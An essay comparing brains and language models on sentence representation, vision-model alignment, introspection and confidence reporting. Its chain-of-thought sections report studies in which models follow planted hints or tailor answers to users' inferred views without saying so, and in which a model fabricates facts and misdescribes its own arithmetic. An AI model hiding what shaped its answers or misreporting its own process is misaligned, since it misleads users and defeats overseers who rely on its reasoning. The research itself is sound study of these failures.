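In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences, in six groups of 18, to separate the effects of vocabulary from those of structure. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add or replace a word or two, while others swap the nouns' roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

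The researchers recruited 39 native English speakers and kept the data from 30, excluding those who moved too much or failed attention checks. The volunteers read each sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner and answered occasional questions about the sentences.

The researchers used *representational similarity analysis* instead of fitting a map. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two brain patterns were and how similar a model's two representations were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities, controlling for sentence length. This avoids the problem of flexible weights, because a model scores well only if sentence pairs with similar representations in the model also produce similar brain patterns.

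Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain recordings, and the language models did no better than a simple average of the words. This is unsurprising because most pairs differ in vocabulary. The test on the 918 pairs within the same groups was more revealing.

| Model | How it represents a sentence | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | Averages the words and ignores their order | −0.204 |
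| Language models | Average result for five transformer networks | −0.045 |
| Graph | Diagrams how the concepts are related | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | Keeps a separate list of numbers for each role | 0.070 |

These are averages over the volunteers for voxels in the brain's language regions. A negative correlation means the pairs a model scored as more alike tended to have less similar brain patterns. The language models did better than the word average but significantly worse than the hybrid. They gave sentences with swapped roles about the same similarity scores as sentences with a changed word, whereas the hybrid and the graph gave the swapped sentences clearly lower scores.

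This is good evidence that these language models organise whole sentences differently from the brain, but it doesn't show that language models can't keep track of roles. Dolan reports that the hybrid relied on GPT-4, itself a language model, to label who did what in each sentence. McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20b represents roles and uses them. Information about roles can affect a network's answers without much affecting the overall similarity between its representations of two sentences. The five networks that Fodor and colleagues tested, including ERNIE 2.0 and SentBERT, are also much older than current chatbots, and several were designed to compress a sentence into a single list of numbers.

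The brain measure also has problems. The best correlation was only 0.070. When other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, their ratings had close to zero correlation with the brain patterns, which the researchers call surprising. If the scans captured the meaning readers took from the sentences, we would expect them to match people's ratings better. The scans may reflect grammatical structure more than overall meaning, or they may be too noisy to capture the distinctions people make.

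### As alike as two animals

A score of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how well one brain predicts another. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose using the similarity between brains as the standard. A model passes if its behaviour is humanlike and its activations match an animal's brain activity at least as closely as another animal's brain activity does. They present this as a test at Marr's level of procedure.

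On common vision tests in macaque IT cortex and human fMRI, models predict brain responses about 90% as accurately as one individual's brain predicts another's. But these figures only cover predictions from model to brain, and Muzellec and Kar found the asymmetry between the two directions in IT cortex too. A model can therefore do nearly as well as a second monkey's brain on one measure but fall short of it on another.

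In the formal version of the test, a model fails if it differs from the animals by systematically more than the animals differ from each other. A small study may not detect a real difference, and recordings from two monkeys allow only one comparison between animals. Passing is therefore informative only if the study includes enough animals for a model to fail.

The result also depends on the kind of map. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, recommend the strictest kind that still predicts one animal's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible. Pairing cells one to one would be too strict, because the number of cells in the human neocortex can differ twofold between people. An ordinary linear map may be too flexible to distinguish the right mechanism from a wrong one.

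A linear map can also be too rigid. Thobani and colleagues trained several copies of a vision network from different random starting points and tried to predict one copy's activity from another's. Linear maps did only moderately well in the middle layers, even though the copies had learned much the same thing. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve that flattens low values, so a linear map missed some of the similarity. When the researchers undid the curve, applied a linear map and restored the curve, they predicted the other copy much better and could distinguish layers more clearly. They report that, in mice and people as well, the right kind of map can be accurate and still distinguish between brain areas.

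Another stricter test is to use a model to control brain activity. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed when researchers used them to design images that would make monkeys' cells fire at chosen levels. Ordinary test photographs resemble those used to fit the models, so a model can do well on them by learning only what usually accompanies a cell's activity. Images designed to control the cell can reveal this.

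Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, asks whether a brain and a model preserve the same changes between images. Suppose we go from a picture of a chair to a picture of a dog, which is a change from something lifeless to something alive. We could make the corresponding change in the brain activity and translate the result into the model's activations. Or we could translate the brain activity first and then make the change in the model. If the two systems treat the change in the same way, both routes should lead to the same place:

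$$\eta(F_B(b)) = F_M(\eta(b))$$

Here $b$ is the brain activity, $F_B$ and $F_M$ are the changes in the brain and in the model, and $\eta$ is the translation. Kamitani's score is 0 if the routes agree perfectly and 1 if they agree no better than chance.

In a simulation, one model kept only an object's position, and another kept only its size, angle and colour. A common measure of similarity gave both models 0.99 against a simulated brain that kept all of these properties. The new score, however, was about 0.02 for the properties each model kept and 0.57 for those it lost.

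Kamitani compared fMRI data from five people with three vision networks. Of the six kinds of change in the main analysis, changes between living and lifeless things were the best preserved, with a score of 0.39 (lower is better). The next best scored 0.52. Changes in meaning matched best between higher visual areas and deeper layers, while simple visual changes, such as brightness, matched best between early visual areas and shallow layers.

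The test has two limits. Kamitani had to define each change using another system, and the three used in the study were all neural networks, which may make a match with networks easier. John Anderson also used the test's equation to build a rival theory that imitates the original with a different representation. If $P' = g \circ P \circ g^{-1}$, then $P' \circ g = g \circ P$, so Anderson's imitation would pass perfectly. Passing would show that the two systems are equivalent under a translation, but not that they carry out the change by the same steps.

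### Which stages the recordings reach

Most of this evidence comes from brain regions that process images or language. Of the stages that Quattrociocchi and colleagues list, it concerns perception, parsing a situation and learned concepts. Many of the animals and people studied only looked at pictures or listened to a story, so they didn't have to decide anything.

Networks may match brain recordings less well when the animals are performing a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two macaques that saw the same 1,320 images both passively and while doing a recognition task. The networks matched the recordings less well during the task. The researchers had expected a better match, because the networks were trained to recognise objects.

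Kar et al. (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, found that networks which pass information only forwards predicted about 50% of the variation in the early part of cells' responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but less than 20% in the later part. Feedback could explain the drop. If the later activity depends on signals that return from other brain areas, a network without them should predict it less well, just when an animal is using what it sees.

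Evidence about memory is more limited. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that the hippocampus's responses to a word reflect the words before it, and that the influence of those earlier words correlates with a language model's attention weights. The hippocampus is important for remembering events, so this suggests a possible link to the work on induction heads. But both findings concern keeping track of earlier words, which is different from remembering an event.

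The match is much poorer in the frontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions. Feather and colleagues report that in one frontal area of monkeys, the best models predicted an animal's neural activity far less well than another monkey's activity did. None of the recordings came from people weighing a doubtful headline, noticing their own uncertainty or deciding how much a mistake would matter.

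## What people and models report about their own reasoning and confidence

The simplest way to find out how someone reached a judgment is to ask. Carla can explain why she distrusted the coffee headline and how sure she was, and a chatbot can answer the same questions. But an explanation is evidence about a process only if that process helped shape it, and psychologists have known for decades that this is not always true of people's explanations.

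In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought was best. About 12% chose the leftmost pair and 40% the rightmost, so position affected the choice. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

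Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often infer the causes of their choices from general beliefs about what causes such choices, rather than observing the causes themselves. In one experiment they discussed, students read about a job applicant called Jill. Details such as her looks, or that she had spilled coffee, appeared in only some versions. The students' reports of how much each detail had influenced them mostly didn't match its actual effect, but they did match the guesses of outsiders who had only considered how such details might influence someone. The students were accurate about what influenced their rating of Jill's intelligence, but so were the outsiders. This suggests that a report by a person or a model shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

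People can explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the volunteer to explain the choice. Volunteers noticed immediately on only about 13% of these trials. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

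In *choice blindness*, people don't notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another, and they explain the substitute as if they had chosen it. Not every such explanation is invented, because someone can miss the swap and still give their true reasons for the original choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeats the experiment with written responses instead of faces. It classifies justifications by whether they draw on the response the person chose or the one the researchers substituted.

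In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in reply to Nisbett and Wilson that people can accurately report what they are attending to, as long as they do so during the task and don't have to explain it. Ana, adding up her shopping, could say "20, write 0, carry 2". But a shopper asked why she chose a pair of stockings has to report a cause she may never have attended to. Even while thinking aloud, nobody could describe the 38-millisecond comparisons in Sternberg's memory experiment. In 2011, Ericsson and two colleagues combined nearly a hundred studies and found that thinking aloud did not measurably change how well people did a task, but having to explain their thoughts did.

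Newer evidence also suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier research indicated. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* criticises that research for relying on small groups of undergraduates and choices with nothing at stake. In its five studies, people were often highly accurate about how they had weighed the features of their options, and more accurate than informed outsiders.

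### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A reasoning model's text looks like someone thinking aloud, but the model also uses it as input to the rest of its computation. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, useful results have to appear in the text in some form. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which written reasoning tended to reflect what produced the answer (that is, to be *faithful*) when the model needed that reasoning to perform well. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

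Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

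Young ran similar tests on 12 models from 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions. Models switched to the answer given in a hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

The type of hint also mattered. The reasoning acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Chance may explain some of this gap, because a model that changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint has nothing to acknowledge. When Young added no written hint and only moved the target answer to the first position, the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier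 conversation" hint were also accidental, and the reasoning in those cases didn't mention the hint, the acknowledgment rate for the remaining switches would be about 50%.

The result also depends on how the reasoning is judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, a method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 99%, while Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 68%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore a poor summary of how faithful a model's reasoning is.

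*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, someone who hears a professor's opinion might look for an argument in its favour and find one that persuades them. Their account would leave out what prompted the search, but the steps it described would be real. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false report, but it doesn't explain all the failures. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

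Planted hints may also be an easy case, because they appear in the question itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The models had access to information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

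Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's preference, depending on the condition. In all 15 models, the reasoning less often included a decision to tailor the answer when the information came through a tool rather than a message, and also when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four. The measure is strict because reasoning that mentions the user's views without a stated decision to follow them counts as a failure.

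None of the shoppers acknowledged the effect of position, so by the standard of these tests they did worse than any of the models. But the comparison is uneven, because the shoppers may have had no way of noticing that effect, while a person who reads a professor's opinion knows that they have read it. A model that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be more like someone who knows about an influence and leaves it out. In a rough keyword count, Young found that GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning referred to the hint in 93% of cases, but its final answers never did. To compare people and models properly, researchers would have to give people the same questions and hints.

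### How much each factor counted

Choices that depend on several factors allow a closer comparison. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, set out a method that compares the weights people say they give to each factor with the weights that their choices reveal. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two homes, $A$ and $B$. A common way to model the choices is

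$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j)}}$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the homes' scores on attribute $j$, such as size, and $w_j$ is how much that attribute counts. If a buyer is equally likely to choose a home with one more point for size or one with two more points for its garden, size counts twice as much per point. Researchers estimate the weights from many choices and then ask the buyer to state them.

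*Worth the Weight*, by Cash and Oppenheimer, applied the method to models and compared them with 436 people on choices between homes with six attributes. GPT-4o's stated weights matched its choices less closely than people's stated weights matched theirs. The 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people.

A model could do well on this test without self-knowledge by choosing as a typical buyer would and then describing a typical buyer. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) made this harder by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, so general knowledge of buyers would not help. When asked for the weights in a new conversation, where they couldn't see their earlier choices, the models still reported them with some accuracy. Extra training in reporting weights also helped when the models chose for new fictional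 people, using weights they had not been taught. The correlation between stated and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

These models did better than an outsider could by guessing, but they may have been reporting a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision. People do this too: Carla may know that she usually considers a site's reputation without noticing whether she did so this morning. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed neither kind of self-knowledge when it falsely claimed to have carried the 1 in adding 36 and 59.

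### Calibration and sensitivity

Reports of confidence are easier to check than reports of reasons, because researchers can compare them with the number of right answers. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. *Sensitivity* is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

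Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| A | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| B | 90% | 70 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 30 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of its 50 answers at 80% are right, and so are 30 of its 50 answers at 60%. To find its sensitivity, we pair each of its 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in $40 \times 20 = 800$ pairs, and the two tie in $40 \times 10 + 30 \times 20 = 1{,}000$:

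$$\frac{800 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000}{70 \times 30} \approx 0.62$$

Guessing would give a sensitivity of 0.5, so Model A's confidence helps little in finding its mistakes. Model B's percentages are inaccurate, because it is always right when it reports 90% confidence and always wrong when it reports 50%, but its sensitivity is 1. An editor who could check only 30 answers would prefer Model B.

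Models' confidence sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones better than people's does. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared confidence in predictions of American football games, using a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and ignores ties. ChatGPT scored 0.61, while people and Gemini both scored 0.17. When a right and a wrong prediction had different confidence ratings, the right one was rated higher about 80% of the time for ChatGPT and 58% for people. The comparison used a small number of games, so the result may not hold for other predictions.

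The same research group found a clearer difference in how people and models respond to failure. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, models did not lower their confidence after doing badly on a task and if anything became more overconfident. The researchers collected the data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Sonnet and Haiku.

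Sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. To allow for this, psychologists estimate $d'$, a person's ability to tell right options from wrong ones. They then estimate meta-$d'$, the ability that would produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings if the person used all the available evidence to judge their own answers. If $d'$ is 1.5 and meta-$d'$ is 1.2, the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 0.8, which means that the confidence ratings leave out some of the information behind the answers.

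*Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (July 2026), reports ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for confidence that models state in words, and about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence calculated from token probabilities. The figures come from different models and tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. When researchers asked models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, over 75% of the responses used just three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. A poor score may therefore reflect how a model reports its uncertainty more than what information it has.

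### Do models lack metacognition entirely?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their metacognitive fault line on the claim that models have no metacognition at all, but Liu and colleagues found that models' metacognitive sensitivity is generally weak to moderate. Even weak sensitivity counts as monitoring, provided that the confidence comes from something inside the model that tracks its accuracy.

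Some of the best evidence comes from the team that studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They found that features that promote declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When the team activated the familiar-name features during a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, Claude stopped declining and made up facts about him. So an internal signal helps determine whether this model answers, which a printed "I don't know" could not have shown.

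The signal tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether Claude knows the answer. When the team asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous one that he didn't write. Recognizing his name had apparently suppressed Claude's tendency to decline.

Behavioural tests also suggest that some models act on their uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe games, based on animal research, in which players do better by acting on whether they know an answer, without having to report it. Models showed some ability to do this. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* extends this work and finds that recent models can base decisions on confidence in their own knowledge. How well they do this depends on whether the question calls for facts or reasoning and whether it is multiple choice.

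But models often fail to use the information they have. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's activations helped predict whether it would succeed, but the model did not adapt its behaviour. Other models could predict their success better than chance but did not improve with experience of the task. In people, monitoring is useful largely because it leads to what Nelson and Narens call control.

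Psychologists also test how well people judge their own memory by asking them, as they study a list, to predict which items they will remember later. GPT models largely failed at an equivalent task, according to Liu and colleagues, though newer models may do better. The failure is hard to interpret because a person has to predict what will stay in memory, while a model may still have the whole list in its input when it is tested. In that case, even accurate predictions from a model would be about a different kind of remembering.

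Written reasoning can make self-assessment worse. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which long reasoning improved reasoning models' answers but reduced the sensitivity of their confidence. In some model families, the smallest model had the best sensitivity. The study used only tasks that involved manipulating digits, so the effect may not be general. But it shows that a model can get better at a task without getting better at judging its own answers. Its monitoring could therefore become less like people's even as its answers become more like theirs.

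### A word inserted into the activations

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and ask whether it can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) describes such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could insert thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

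A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an inserted thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before writing the concept word, since otherwise it could have inferred the insertion from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025 and since surpassed, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials without one, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely.

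In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean". The model denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected its text but not its report of what it detected. When Lindsey instead asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the experiment, only two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the inserted concept.

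In an experiment resembling choice blindness, Lindsey placed an out-of-context word, such as "bread", in Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model tended to call the word an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant to write the word if Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activations before that reply. Its answer depended on both its earlier internal state and whether the word fit the conversation, though Lindsey could mislead it by changing that state.

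Several groups have since repeated the main experiment on open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated it in Qwen-32B and also looked for weaker signs of detection in the model's output probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two much larger models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in 54% of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time.

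Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A model may name the inserted word correctly because the insertion makes it more likely to produce that word, whether or not it has detected anything. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of it.

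An insertion might also make the model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions, but Lederman and Mahowald found a partial effect on questions closer to the original. At one setting where Qwen often reported insertions, it also falsely reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported inserted thoughts more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detects insertions through features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that promote the answer "no". Naming the inserted concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers. Before its later training, the model reported inserted thoughts about equally often with and without an insertion.

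In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose instead that the models detect irregularities in general, rather than changes to their activations specifically. They added trials in which they inserted no concept into the activations, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as insertions too. Even when the researchers added an answer option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. On this account, the models do detect something, but this is closer to noticing that a sentence is odd than to observing one's own thoughts.

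In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open-weight models did no better than guessing when reporting interventions, although probes could identify the same interventions from the models' activations with 96% and 75% accuracy. A model trained for the task detected them almost perfectly, so ordinary models may have the information without having learned to report it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%.

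People don't always recognise an outside influence on their brains either. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated part of the parietal cortex in patients awake during brain surgery. Some patients reported a strong desire to move a hand or foot, which they experienced as their own. With stronger stimulation, some believed they had moved when they hadn't. So a model that doesn't notice an inserted concept isn't necessarily less introspective than a person in a similar situation.

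### Different ways to monitor

Lindsey's strictest criterion for introspection is that a model must represent something about its own state, not merely turn that state into words. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this. Singh and colleagues show why with an imaginary program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a program could detect insertions reliably without representing any thought as its own. It might be useful to an engineer, but it would be poor evidence of humanlike self-awareness.

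People may also use shortcuts when they monitor their own thinking. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter gave people arithmetic problems and less than a second to decide whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. People who had often seen two numbers together in one kind of problem, such as a sum, were more likely to think they could recall the answer to a new problem of another kind with the same numbers, such as a product. They were misled by the familiar numbers, much as Claude seems to have been misled by Karpathy's name.

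This similarity is more specific than a matching confidence score because it concerns how and why monitoring fails. It is still limited evidence of a shared process, since familiarity is usually a good guide to knowledge and quite different systems could come to rely on it. Researchers could test the similarity by repeating an invented name many times in a model's input without adding any facts about the person. If repetition alone made the model stop declining to answer questions about that person, its monitoring would share a weakness with the monitoring that Reder and Ritter studied in people.
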